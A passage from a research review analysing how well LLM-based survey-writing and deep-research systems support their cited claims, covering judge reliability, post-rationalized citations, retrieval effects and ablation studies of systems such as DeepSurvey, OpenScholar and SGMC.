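Under MiMo-V2.5, DeepSurvey has a recall of 0.630 and a precision of 0.569. The judge therefore found 37% of its claims unsupported, which would be about 30 in a survey with 80 cited sentences. It also rejected 43% of the citations, either because the claim as a whole lacked support or because the cited paper added no support.

Nearly all the papers DeepSurvey cites exist (its valid citation ratio is 0.996), but unsupported claims are still common in its surveys. It is harder to know how common, because an unusually strict judge may have rejected some claims that the sources do support. Yang and colleagues do not include human-written surveys in their main citation comparison, so there is no human score to help estimate how many.

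The scores also leave out most of the text. DeepSurvey's surveys contain 2,105 citations in 7,335 sentences, so at least 71% of sentences have no citation and do not count as claims under the protocol. At most about 18% of all sentences both had a citation and passed the test. Many uncited sentences are transitions or summaries that need no source, but a false statement without a citation does not lower recall or precision.

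### Why content scores do not measure truth

Papers on survey-writing systems usually report content scores beside the citation scores. In the protocol from Wang and colleagues, a language model gives a survey up to five points each for covering the main topics, having a logical structure and staying on the subject. The model can award full marks without opening the sources, so a wrong figure for heat deaths would not lower the score.

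When Yang and colleagues applied this scale to AutoSurvey and DeepSurvey, both scored 5 out of 5 on all three criteria, even though their citation recall differed (0.440 against 0.630). The scale has become too easy for current models.

Yang and colleagues replaced it with a 10-point scale with 11 criteria, including critical analysis and specificity. The new scale separates the systems better, but it still doesn't measure whether sources support the claims. SurveyX has the highest relevance score of the five systems, 9.33, but the lowest citation recall. LiRA has the lowest total content score, yet its recall is slightly higher than AutoSurvey's.

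The content judge seems fairly reliable. Yang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well its preferences between surveys matched those of human experts. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The judge's average kappa with the experts was 0.646, close to the 0.696 between the experts themselves. Its scores also hardly changed when it rated the same surveys again.

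This validation does not extend to the citation scores, because the experts chose between whole surveys and could do so without checking any references. Yang and colleagues ran no separate stability study for the citation judge. They argue that earlier research has shown natural language inference to be useful for checking facts. This reasonably supports using the method, but it does not show how often MiMo-V2.5 misjudges a citation. The differences between judges in the recall table suggest that the errors could be large.

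In a better test, people would label several hundred claims as supported or unsupported, including claims the judge accepted, and researchers would compare each label with the judge's verdict. They could then estimate how many unsupported claims the judge accepts and how many supported claims it rejects.

### When the judge reads notes instead of papers

In the formulas, *R* is a set of papers. A system with an evidence base also has notes on those papers, which are shorter and easier to check claims against, but using the notes instead of the papers changes what recall measures.

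If a survey repeats the earlier note that gave the 12 °C figure without the word "asphalt", a judge checking the claim against the note will find full support, while a judge checking it against the paper should find none. Recall against notes can reach 1 even when every note is wrong, as long as the writing model copies them faithfully.

For systems that write from notes, researchers could calculate recall against both the notes and the papers to help separate note-taking errors from writing errors, which a single recall score cannot do. Suppose recall were 0.90 against the notes and 0.70 against the papers. If the judge is right, at least 20% of the claims match the notes but not the papers, and those errors arose when the model took the notes. Claims that match neither are more likely to come from the writing stage.

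### Citations for claims that came from memory

A claim can pass the test against the full paper even if the model never used that paper. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the system also retrieved the document and the document influenced the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory, then look for a document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and they call this *post-rationalization*.

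Some systems are designed to write the text first and look for evidence afterwards. In the review by Schreieder and colleagues, 18% of the methods that use outside sources do this. Retrieving documents before writing makes faithful citations more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. They collected its answers to real search questions, took a short phrase from a cited statement and added it to a different document. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document. It did so in 12% of cases when the document was irrelevant and chosen at random, and in 57% when the document was relevant but uncited in the original answer.

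Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

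With relevant but uncited documents, the citation moved in 14% to 15% of cases on two of the three Wikipedia-based datasets and 9% on the third. On a dataset of web pages, it moved in 3%. These rates are far below 57%, but the two studies used different models and scored different sets of answers. Wallat and colleagues scored only answers that repeated the phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan scored every answer because the model repeated the phrase in 60% to 74% of cases even when they had added nothing to the documents.

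Khan and Bhuyan also show that the test can be badly misleading without a control. When they added the words to a document that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited that document somewhere. Without the added words, the rate was 100%, so the high rate is not evidence that the words caused the citations.

They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The training did not make the citations more faithful. The sample was large enough to detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible.

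These experiments show that a few matching words can attract a citation. They don't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may well have learned about Ledger from the article and then cited the wrong document. The added words can also look like real evidence in a passage about Batman and the Joker. Still, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found similar evidence by tracing which components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct determine whether it adds a citation. The process relies heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same person or thing appears in both the answer and the document.

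In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether a model answers from memory. They replaced a fact, such as a year, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false year had relied on the passages, while one that still gave the original year had relied on memory.

Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

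The rates depend on the experiment's design. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.5% when the false year was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off, presumably because the model relies less on a passage with an absurd date. About a quarter of the same model's answers gave both years and included a warning that the source seemed wrong. Three human annotators also checked 120 of these answers. Their majority judgment matched the automatic label in 83% of cases, and most disagreements were over answers labelled as coming from the passages.

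Abbas and colleagues then ran a support checker on the answers, using a small model trained for natural language inference. It could not distinguish claims made from memory from those based on the passages, and three alternative checkers did no better. They argue that support checking can't detect when a model answers from memory, because the model chooses a citation that agrees with its answer.

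This is true in ordinary use, because a passage that contains the correct year supports the claim wherever the claim came from. But it does not explain the experiment's result, because the researchers had removed the correct year from every passage. A good checker should have rejected all the claims from memory. The checkers' failure to do so suggests that they were poor at noticing a wrong year. Large language models may be better at this, and researchers could test this by giving them the same altered passages.

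An unfaithful citation may not harm a reader who wants to confirm one fact, as long as the source supports the claim. It matters more when the source contradicts what the model learned in training, for instance because a newer study has corrected an older figure. The model may then repeat the old figure and cite the new study.

Researchers may also want to know whether an evidence base is responsible for a good score. A writing model could ignore the notes, write a familiar fact from memory and attach a suitable title from the list of papers. Recall would count the claim as supported, although the notes contributed nothing. To rule this out, researchers could apply the method from Abbas and colleagues to the notes by changing "12 °C" to "3 °C" in one note, running the writing stage again and checking whether the figure in the survey changes too.

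## How far does retrieval alone reduce unsupported claims, and what remains?

An intermediate layer is worth adding only if it does better than retrieval alone. The simplest form of RAG searches once before the model writes and does not record which passage each sentence came from. Schreieder and colleagues point out that developers have to extend it if they want citations.

### OpenScholar and the gain from real papers

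A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built OpenScholar, which answers research questions with cited text, and published the results in *Nature* in February 2026. *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024) describes the design. The system searches more than 45 million open-access papers, indexed as about 250 million passages. One model retrieves candidate passages, and a second, called a *reranker*, sorts them by relevance. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which the team trained from Llama 3.1, then drafts the answer. It writes feedback on its own draft, retrieves more papers to fill the gaps and revises. These steps go beyond plain RAG, but the system still drafts directly from passages, without notes or comparisons.

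The team tested OpenScholar on ScholarQABench, a set of about 3,000 questions from experts in four fields. GPT-4o alone fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). Asai reports that on the 100 computer science questions, GPT-4o alone scored 0.1 out of 100 on citation F1, which combines recall and precision and is low if either is low. It scored 39.5 with OpenScholar's paper store, search and feedback.

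That is a large improvement, but 39.5 is still a low score. If recall and precision were equal, each would be about 40%, and most claims would lack full support. The team added the search, reranker and feedback together, so the comparison does not show what a single search would achieve.

Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with ones written by experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time, those from GPT-4o with the OpenScholar pipeline 70% of the time, and those from GPT-4o alone 32% of the time. In the team's earlier evaluation, experts said they liked how comprehensive and well organised the answers were, but an answer can have both qualities and still misreport its sources.

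Some newer models may still invent references when answering ScholarQABench questions. In *Zero hallucinated citations*, Koellinger and Ugot report fabrication rates of 59% for GPT-5.2 and 62% for Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 of these questions. They were testing their own product, SciWeave, which they say fabricated no references. However, Queen and Zou found that some later models rarely fabricate references.

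### What audits of deep-research tools have found

Deep-research tools repeat the retrieval step many times. The model searches the web, reads some pages, decides what to look for next and eventually writes a long report with links.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models the same search agent and had them write reports on research questions. A program then extracted the cited claims and fetched the linked pages. For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but an LLM judge found support for only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. A working link to a relevant page is therefore little evidence that a claim is accurate. The study drew on 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model was tested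 on only about 30.

Other audits have found very different rates. *DeepTRACE*, by Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), tests nine configurations of commercial products on 303 questions. *ReportBench* (2025) tests tools on writing academic surveys, while *ResearcherBench* (2025) uses questions from the frontiers of research. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examines agents' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level tasks.

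| Audit | Systems | Share of claims or citations with support |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 frontier models with one search agent | 39% to 77% |
| Venkit and colleagues | Deep-research modes of five products | 50% to 79% |
| *ReportBench* | OpenAI and Gemini Deep Research | 79% and 73% |
| *ResearcherBench* | Products from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI | 69% to 86% |
| DeepResearch Bench | OpenAI Deep Research, Claude with search and others | 78% to 94% |
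| *OpenBioRQ* | GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 | 37% fully, 47% partly |

Differences in how judges treat partial support may be one reason for the spread. *OpenBioRQ*, in the last row, has a separate category for it, and nearly half of its 4,649 real citations fall there. A judge with only two options would produce a rate of 84%, near the top of the table, if it accepted all of these citations, and 37%, below every other rate, if it rejected them all. Onweller and colleagues' judge is strict, since it fails any claim whose facts are absent from the page or uncertain. Their program also applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which the model may not have intended.

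These rates cover only text with citations. In *ResearcherBench*, sources supported 84% of the cited content from OpenAI's tool, but only about a third of its content had a citation. In *ReportBench*, uncited statements were mostly accurate, at 96% for OpenAI's tool and 92% for Gemini's, higher than the share of cited statements that matched their sources. Many uncited statements are probably common knowledge, which is easier to get right than a specific finding.

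Venkit and colleagues also counted the relevant statements, cited or not, that none of a report's listed sources supported. The rate was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep-research mode, 54% for Gemini's and 97.5% for Perplexity's. The highest figures are hard to believe because, in the same table, an average Perplexity report had about six citations, three or four of them accurate, yet only about one report in six contained a relevant statement with support. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The judge's verdicts on support also correlated with human labels at only 0.62. It is safer to conclude that unsupported statements are common in these tools than to rank the tools by these percentages.

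### When the search misses the right source

A model can't report a study that the search did not find. In *ReportBench*, both commercial tools found under 4% of the references in the expert surveys, or fewer than six of the 153 works that a survey cites on average. *ReportBench* treats this as a secondary measure because many of those works support the same points. But a tool that finds so few can easily miss a study that contradicts the others.

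Results may differ between fields because search engines cover some fields better than others. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 reviews that their SGMC system had written for users of an online service, and grouped them by subject. Citation recall was 74% in education, 81% in economics, 83% in physics, 84% in basic medicine and 86% in computer science. They suggest that the system finds fewer suitable papers to cite in the social sciences because its search engine covers those fields poorly.

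This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Economics is also a social science, and its recall is close to that of physics, although its precision is the lowest of the five fields (71%). It may also be harder for the judge to match claims with the qualitative findings common in education research. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the system a complete set of papers in each field. If education still scored lower, search coverage could not be the only reason.

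When a search fails, a model may give no answer rather than make a false claim. In *MuninAI* (2026), three models performed worse with five retrieved abstracts than with no documents. When the relevant paper was missing, the two Qwen models concluded that the information was unavailable and declined to answer, although they could answer some of the same questions from memory. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions. Failing to answer is a poor result for a question-answering system, but a writer that must support every claim with a source should leave out claims it can't find a source for.

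Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested how models perform when they have to find the evidence themselves. Six flagship models answered 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, three times each. In one condition, the models had only the documents that contained the answer. In the other, they had the whole collection and had to find the right documents with search tools. When the models had to search, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points for GPT-5.6-sol and by 18 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, with the other four models in between. They also made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls.

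Even when the models were given the right documents, between 11% and 17% of answers were wrong, and the errors were concentrated in questions that required several linked look-ups. All six models correctly answered every question that needed two look-ups. Their accuracy fell to between 55% and 86% when five were needed, although there were only seven such questions. The grading program looked for the expected answer inside the response, and Sánchez warns that some conclusions depend on this choice. The pattern still suggests that better search alone would leave errors in claims that combine several documents. Comparisons made in advance might help with those claims.

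### When the retrieved text does not contain the answer

A passage can be relevant to a question without answering it. A search on street trees and heat deaths might return the asphalt study, for example. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a retrieved text as *sufficient* for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. The answer need not be true, so a text that gives a wrong figure for heat deaths is still sufficient for a question about that figure.

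A search can be judged by whether the text it returns is sufficient to answer the question, even before anyone knows the right answer. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to make this judgement, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It rated the supplied text insufficient for 55% of the questions in one widely used multi-step set.

Joren and colleagues compared how often models declined to answer with and without retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without the text and 19% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%. The researchers suggest that having any text makes a model more confident, even if the text does not contain the answer.

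Models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from memory, and some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. They count as successes in a question-answering test, but in a cited report each would be an unsupported claim, because a reader who opened the source would not find the answer there.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, found that retrieval usually made models more likely to admit that they lacked the information to answer. They tested 27 models on 300 questions about features that the video game *Minecraft* gained after March 2025. The models could search only an older copy of the game's wiki, so the correct response was to admit that the information was missing. Thirteen of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 40 configurations. A single search that returned five passages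 raised the rate of correct admissions in 38 of the 40.

Thakur and colleagues found no significant association between a model's release date and how often its answers acknowledged a gap, so newer training may not explain the difference. The type of question may matter more. Thakur and colleagues asked, for example, how much protection copper horse armour gives. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper, which makes the gap easy to see, and Gemma 4 31B's answer noted it. Joren and colleagues used questions whose answers a model might already know, so it may be more likely to fill the gap.

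Clear instructions can also greatly reduce unsupported claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions, some parts of which the texts did not cover. When told only that the text was reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding a sentence that told the models to answer only from the text and to state what it did not cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

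Even with the instruction, the models tended to overstate what the source said, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the required score is 6.5". Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as judge, found added claims like these in 17% of Haiku's answers to the covered parts and 19% of Llama's. Haiku, judging the same answers, found them in only 2% and 8%, and Mohammadi's own labels were not always consistent either. The experiment is also small, with 30 cases written by one person. Still, overstatement was also the most common fault in Wang and colleagues' hand check of AutoSurvey.

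An extra line in the prompt can stop a model from filling gaps, and adding one takes far less work than building an evidence base. Overstatement is harder to prevent, and it can enter a note as easily as an answer.

### When the model relies on memory

A model may answer from memory even when the right passage is in its input, as Abbas and colleagues showed with their altered passages. Asai notes that OpenScholar sometimes cites a paper it has not retrieved, and that the paper may not exist. In the public demo, these citations have no link, so a careful reader can spot them.

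A model relying on memory can also wrongly claim that something doesn't exist. When Thakur and colleagues asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that there was no such item and that it would therefore give no protection. The armour does exist, and it gives four points of protection. The model had treated its lack of any record of the item as evidence that the item did not exist. Without retrieval, extended reasoning made this kind of error more common. It significantly lowered the rate at which models correctly admitted they didn't know in 8 of the 13 models that could switch it on or off, and raised the rate in none. A model writing a literature review could make the same mistake by claiming that nobody had studied a question because it had found no study.

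Models can also rely too heavily on retrieved text. Venkit and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, ClashEval, in which models adopted incorrect retrieved content over their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time. A system that must stay faithful to its sources should usually follow the text, but errors in the text then pass into the report.

### When the model has more to read

Retrieving more text should make the input more likely to contain the answer, but the gain can shrink quickly. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, the share of questions with sufficient context rose modestly. Raising it again to 10,000 made almost no difference.

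Retrieving more text may also do harm. Thakur and colleagues found that models admitted less often that the wiki lacked an answer when each search returned ten passages instead of five. Letting models request up to two more rounds of searching significantly lowered correct admissions in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on questions that the wiki did answer rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

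Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls an agent could make when writing cited reports. The table gives the share of cited claims the judge considered supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every depth, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models are overloaded with information. If so, a short set of notes or excerpts might help.

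However, the experiment changes more than the amount of text. An agent that has searched 150 times may write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. Researchers could check this by fixing the claims in advance and varying only how many other pages the model has in its input. More searching also does not always lower accuracy. Venkit and colleagues found that 79% of citations were accurate in GPT-5's deep-research mode, compared with 31% in its ordinary web-search mode, though the two modes may differ in other ways.

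### The scores an intermediate layer has to beat

Long surveys test retrieval differently because the output grows as well as the input. Zhang and colleagues compare plain RAG with two multi-stage systems at four survey lengths. The table gives citation recall.

| Survey length in tokens | Plain RAG | AutoSurvey | SurveyX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 78% | 82% | 86% |
| 16,000 | 71% | 81% | 85% |
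| 32,000 | 80% | 83% | 85% |
| 64,000 | 69% | 82% | 85% |

Plain RAG gets worse overall as surveys get longer, though its recall is higher at 32,000 tokens than at 8,000. Its precision falls more consistently, from 72% to 62%. The multi-stage systems hardly change with length. Zhang and colleagues attribute plain RAG's decline to errors that build up over a longer process. AutoSurvey's stability suggests that a system can avoid much of this decline without notes by writing one subsection at a time, since each is then about as hard to write in a long survey as in a short one.

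A stronger model can also make up for a simpler process. Zhang and colleagues gave three newer models an academic search tool and asked for surveys of 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 reached a recall of 87% and Gemini-3 reached 86%, level with SurveyX, which used an older GPT-4 model. DeepSeek-R1 reached 81%. Gemini-3's precision was 86%, well above SurveyX's 78%, while GPT-5.2's was slightly below SurveyX's. These comparisons are rough because the scores don't all come from the same judge. They are also limited to 8,000-token surveys, since the models did not reliably write longer ones when asked. SGMC scored 98% with GPT-4.1, so a more elaborate process may still add something.

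Zhang and colleagues' larger test, on 195 computer science topics, better shows how much room for improvement plain RAG leaves. At 64,000 tokens, plain RAG's recall was 65%, compared with 70% for AutoSurvey. Plain RAG fell 28 points short of human-written surveys, and SGMC closed more than three-quarters of that gap. They did not run Gemini-3 or GPT-5.2 on these topics, so it is unclear how much of the gap a newer model with a search tool would close by itself.

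## Which parts of these systems reduce unsupported claims?

An ablation experiment removes one part of a system and measures what changes. It can separate effects that a comparison of whole systems mixes together, such as those of better search and better notes. Few published ablations of survey-writing systems were designed to study unsupported claims, and several measure only writing quality. DeepSurvey's ablation is the most useful because it covers most of the system's parts and reports citation scores as well as content scores.

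### DeepSurvey with one part missing

Yang and colleagues built seven reduced versions of DeepSurvey. The table gives each version's citation recall, precision and valid citation ratio, along with a model's score out of 10 for the depth of the content.

| Version | Recall | Precision | Valid citations | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.630 | 0.569 | 0.996 | 7.897 |
| Fixed database instead of search along citations | 0.447 | 0.406 | 0.970 | 7.052 |
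| Abstracts instead of notes on full papers | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.989 | 7.218 |
| No clustering or comparison | 0.636 | 0.574 | 0.998 | 7.346 |
| No outline or citation checks during writing | 0.593 | 0.509 | 0.610 | 6.384 |
| No refinement | 0.613 | 0.537 | 0.994 | 7.362 |
| Simple review loop instead of planning agent | 0.591 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 7.622 |
| No code reports | 0.617 | 0.567 | 0.995 | 7.655 |

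Replacing the search lowers recall by 0.183, and removing the structured writer leaves 39% of citations without a match. Most of the other changes in the citation columns are too small to interpret. Over three runs of the full system, the standard deviation was 0.047 for recall and 0.050 for precision. Yang and colleagues do not report standard deviations for the reduced versions. If those results also average three runs with a similar spread, two versions would have to differ by about 0.1 in recall or precision for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only replacing the search makes a difference that large.

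Removing notes, the structured writer, refinement or code reports lowers both recall and precision slightly. These drops are not independent evidence that the parts help, because each is measured against the same full-system score. If that score was 0.03 too high by chance, most of these parts would appear to help even if none did.

The depth scores are easier to interpret. Their standard deviation was 0.172, so by the same reasoning a difference of about 0.4 would be enough. Removing any one of notes, comparison or refinement lowers the score by more than that.

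### Retrieval matters most, but the test is extreme

The version with the fixed database cited badly, and the judge also rated its surveys as largely off topic. Its relevance score fell from 9.3 to 1.3 and its comprehensiveness score from 8.9 to 3.3. Yang and colleagues do not name the database. If it was AutoSurvey's computer science collection, the system would have had little to cite on most topics, since 20 of the 25 in the main evaluation are outside that field.

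The result therefore shows how badly the system does without the right papers, but not how much following citations improves on an ordinary search of the same collection.

Three systems with similar retrieval had almost identical recall. DeepSurvey with the fixed database scored 0.447, LiRA 0.442 and AutoSurvey 0.440. LiRA has no search of its own and used AutoSurvey's. Because the three systems write in very different ways, the match could mean that recall depends on the available papers and hardly at all on the writing process. It could also be a coincidence, since AutoSurvey and LiRA score far apart under the other judges.

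Better evidence comes from AutoSurvey. According to DeepSurvey's published sample note on that system, removing retrieval drastically lowered citation quality, while removing a reflection step slightly affected content quality. A model wrote the note, but one would expect citations to get worse when a model has to cite from memory.

### Checks during writing keep the references real

The version without the structured writer generates text directly from the retrieval results. Its recall is only 0.037 lower than the full system's, a difference that could be due to chance. This difference probably understates the harm from removing the writer. Yang and colleagues define a valid citation as one that the program could parse and use in the evaluation, so recall and precision seem to leave out the 39% of citations that were not valid.

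Multiplying precision by the valid share gives a rough estimate of the share of all citations that both match a real paper and bear on their claim.

| Version | Precision × valid share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.569 × 0.996 | 0.57 |
| Fixed database | 0.406 × 0.970 | 0.39 |
| No outline or citation checks | 0.509 × 0.610 | 0.31 |

By this measure, removing the structured writer does more harm than replacing the search. However, without its usual writing process, the system might format many citations badly, which also makes them invalid. Checking a few hundred rejected citations by hand would show how many of the cited papers exist.

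The ablation also removes several things at once, including the outline, the assignment of papers to subsections and the checks that send faulty paragraphs back to the model. The checks most likely explain the difference in valid citations, because a program that looks up every title in a list can catch nearly every invented one, while an outline has no comparable safeguard. Yang and colleagues could test this by keeping the outline and turning off only the checks.

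Retrieval and the structured writer therefore account for most of DeepSurvey's measured reliability, but they seem to affect different errors. Retrieving suitable papers makes it more likely that a cited source supports the claim, while the structured writer mainly ensures that the source exists and that a reader can find it.

There is only weak evidence that refinement reduces unsupported claims, even though it includes a step that compares claims with their citations. Recall was 0.613 without refinement, 0.591 with a simple loop of review and revision, and 0.630 with the planning agent. Yang and colleagues argue that the planning agent does better because it works with the draft, the evidence and the revision history together. That may be right, but the differences could be due to chance. The simple loop did raise the total content score from 7.885 to 8.153, so revision can improve the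 judge's rating of a survey without improving its citations.

A further experiment, using the smaller MiMo-V2-Flash model, removed refinement of subsections, sections and the whole survey, both separately and together. DeepSurvey checks claims against citations when it refines subsections. Without subsection refinement, the score for academic rigour was 9.0, compared with 8.9 for the full system. With all three levels removed, it fell to 7.4. Yang and colleagues report only content scores for this experiment, so it can't show whether the check works.

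### Comparison adds depth

Removing the clusters and comparisons leaves recall at 0.636 and precision at 0.574, both very slightly higher than in the full system. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a mild trade-off between depth and reliability. But the differences are at most about an eighth of a standard deviation, so there is no good evidence that comparison makes citations worse, and no sign that it makes them better.

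Its effect on content is much clearer. Without it, depth falls from 7.897 to 7.346. The largest losses are in specificity, from 8.2 to 7.3, and in novelty and insight, from 7.9 to 7.1.

The loss of specificity makes it harder to compare recall between the two versions, because vague claims are easier to support than precise ones. Almost any study of street trees supports the claim that trees affect temperature, but very few support the claim that they cool asphalt by 12 °C on August afternoons. If the full system makes more precise claims and its sources support them just as often, the comparison step may be improving accuracy in a way that recall does not measure. To find out, researchers would need to match claims for precision before comparing recall.

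An average over all claims could also hide an effect on claims that cite several papers, where comparison should matter most. Yang and colleagues do not report recall separately for those claims.

Extra detail can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefits of the code reports with a sample from a survey on hallucination. In the sample, the model proposes a software pipeline that combines methods from several papers, then writes that case studies have validated such pipelines, with hallucination rates falling by 30% to 40%. It names no source for the case studies, and it had only just proposed the pipeline itself. A judge that scores specificity without opening the sources could well reward this passage.

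### What "without notes" really removes

The version without notes replaces notes on full papers with abstracts, so it removes everything the system learned from the body of each paper as well as the structure of the notes. The fall in recall from 0.630 to 0.600, if it is real, could come from losing that information rather than the structure, so the comparison does not directly test whether notes reduce unsupported claims.

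In effect, the experiment compares a model's long summary of a paper's full text with the abstract, a short summary usually written by the researchers who did the work. Surveys based on the long summaries are clearly deeper, but their advantage in citation support is small enough to be due to chance.

If the judge also read only abstracts, it would have favoured the version that wrote from abstracts, and the experiment would underestimate the value of reading full texts.

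### SGMC's repeated rounds

Zhang and colleagues removed SGMC's three memories one at a time, using surveys of 8,000 tokens on 20 language-model topics. The figures are percentages.

| Version | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.17 | 89.28 |
| One round of searching and outlining | 94.38 | 88.56 |
| One round of extraction and writing | 97.86 | 79.02 |
| No revision after feedback | 97.78 | 80.82 |

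With one round of extraction and writing, the judge still found support for nearly 98% of claims (recall). This suggests that the fall of about ten points in precision is not strong evidence that returning to the papers prevents unsupported claims.

Precision can fall while recall stays the same because surplus citations lower only precision. With one round of extraction, about 21% of citations failed, but only 2% of claims lacked support. Unless those claims had very many citations each, most of the failed citations must have been surplus ones, attached to claims that other papers already supported.

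The repeated rounds and the feedback therefore seem to have removed mostly surplus citations. This saves readers time opening papers that don't help, but it hardly changes the number of unsupported claims. The share of unsupported claims rises more, from 1.8% to 5.6%, in the version with a single round of searching and outlining. As in DeepSurvey, finding suitable papers seems to matter most for supporting claims.

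These differences are also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report no variation between runs. A recall of 98% leaves almost no room for improvement, so the test could easily miss a benefit from the other two memories. The test also uses short surveys, although the team designed SGMC to stop errors building up over long ones. The same ablation at 64,000 tokens, or on the harder set of 195 topics, would be more informative.

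The experiment doesn't test whether extracting snippets from papers is better than giving the writer whole pages, because even the version with one round extracts snippets before it writes.

### Does a plan reduce hallucination?

An outline or plan is the simplest intermediate representation. In an earlier experiment, *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) tested one with human readers. Models wrote the related-work section of a research paper from the paper's abstract and the abstracts of the works to cite. In the planned condition, they also received a plan that specified how many sentences and words to write and which work to cite in which sentence.

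Six people with research experience in machine learning compared planned and unplanned texts side by side, looking for content that did not come from the abstracts. The study covered 160 papers, each with three citations, and the team analysed the 112 on which the annotators agreed.

| Model | Texts compared | With hallucinations, no plan | With hallucinations, plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 58 | 34 | 19 |
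| GPT-4 | 54 | 16 | 6 |

Without a plan, Llama 2-Chat often made up citations. The plan might prevent this because it names the works to cite. It contains no findings, however, so it doesn't give the model any of the papers' results.

The plans came from the human-written sections that the models were meant to reproduce, so they contained a researcher's decisions about how to order and group the works. A user might supply such a plan, but an automatic system has to make its own. Agarwal and colleagues also tested plans written by the models. With these, GPT-4's wording was closer to the human version than with no plan, but not as close as with the human-derived plans. The hallucination counts cover only the human-derived plans.

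The planned texts were also much shorter. On the main test set, the average length fell from 285 to 191 words for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat and from 215 to 125 words for GPT-4. If the number of hallucinations were proportional to length, shortening alone would reduce the count from 34 to about 23 for Llama 2-Chat and from 16 to about 9 for GPT-4. The actual counts were 19 and 6, so length could explain most of the improvement. This estimate is rough because the average lengths do not come from the annotated texts alone. Asking for equally short texts without a plan would show how much of the improvement comes from length.

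The same study also tested a method closer to note-taking, in which GPT-3.5 wrote a line or two about each cited work, then merged and paraphrased these lines into a section. Agarwal and colleagues compared the results with the human-written section using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. Writing the section in one step scored 29.7, while the separate lines scored 26.5 and the merged version 24.4. This is weak evidence against notes, because a text can share fewer words with the human version and still be accurate.

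Agarwal and colleagues also tested the effect of a single check, which few of the other ablations do. They asked a model to rank papers by relevance and to argue for and against including each one, supporting its arguments with sentences copied from the paper's abstract. If a copied sentence was not in the abstract, the system asked again. Removing only this check made the rankings slightly but significantly worse in a test with 100 query abstracts and three repetitions. The experiment tested the choice of papers, not the claims in the finished text, but it shows that requiring exact quotations can improve a model's decisions. A program can check these quotations with little computation.

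### Ablations that measure only the writing

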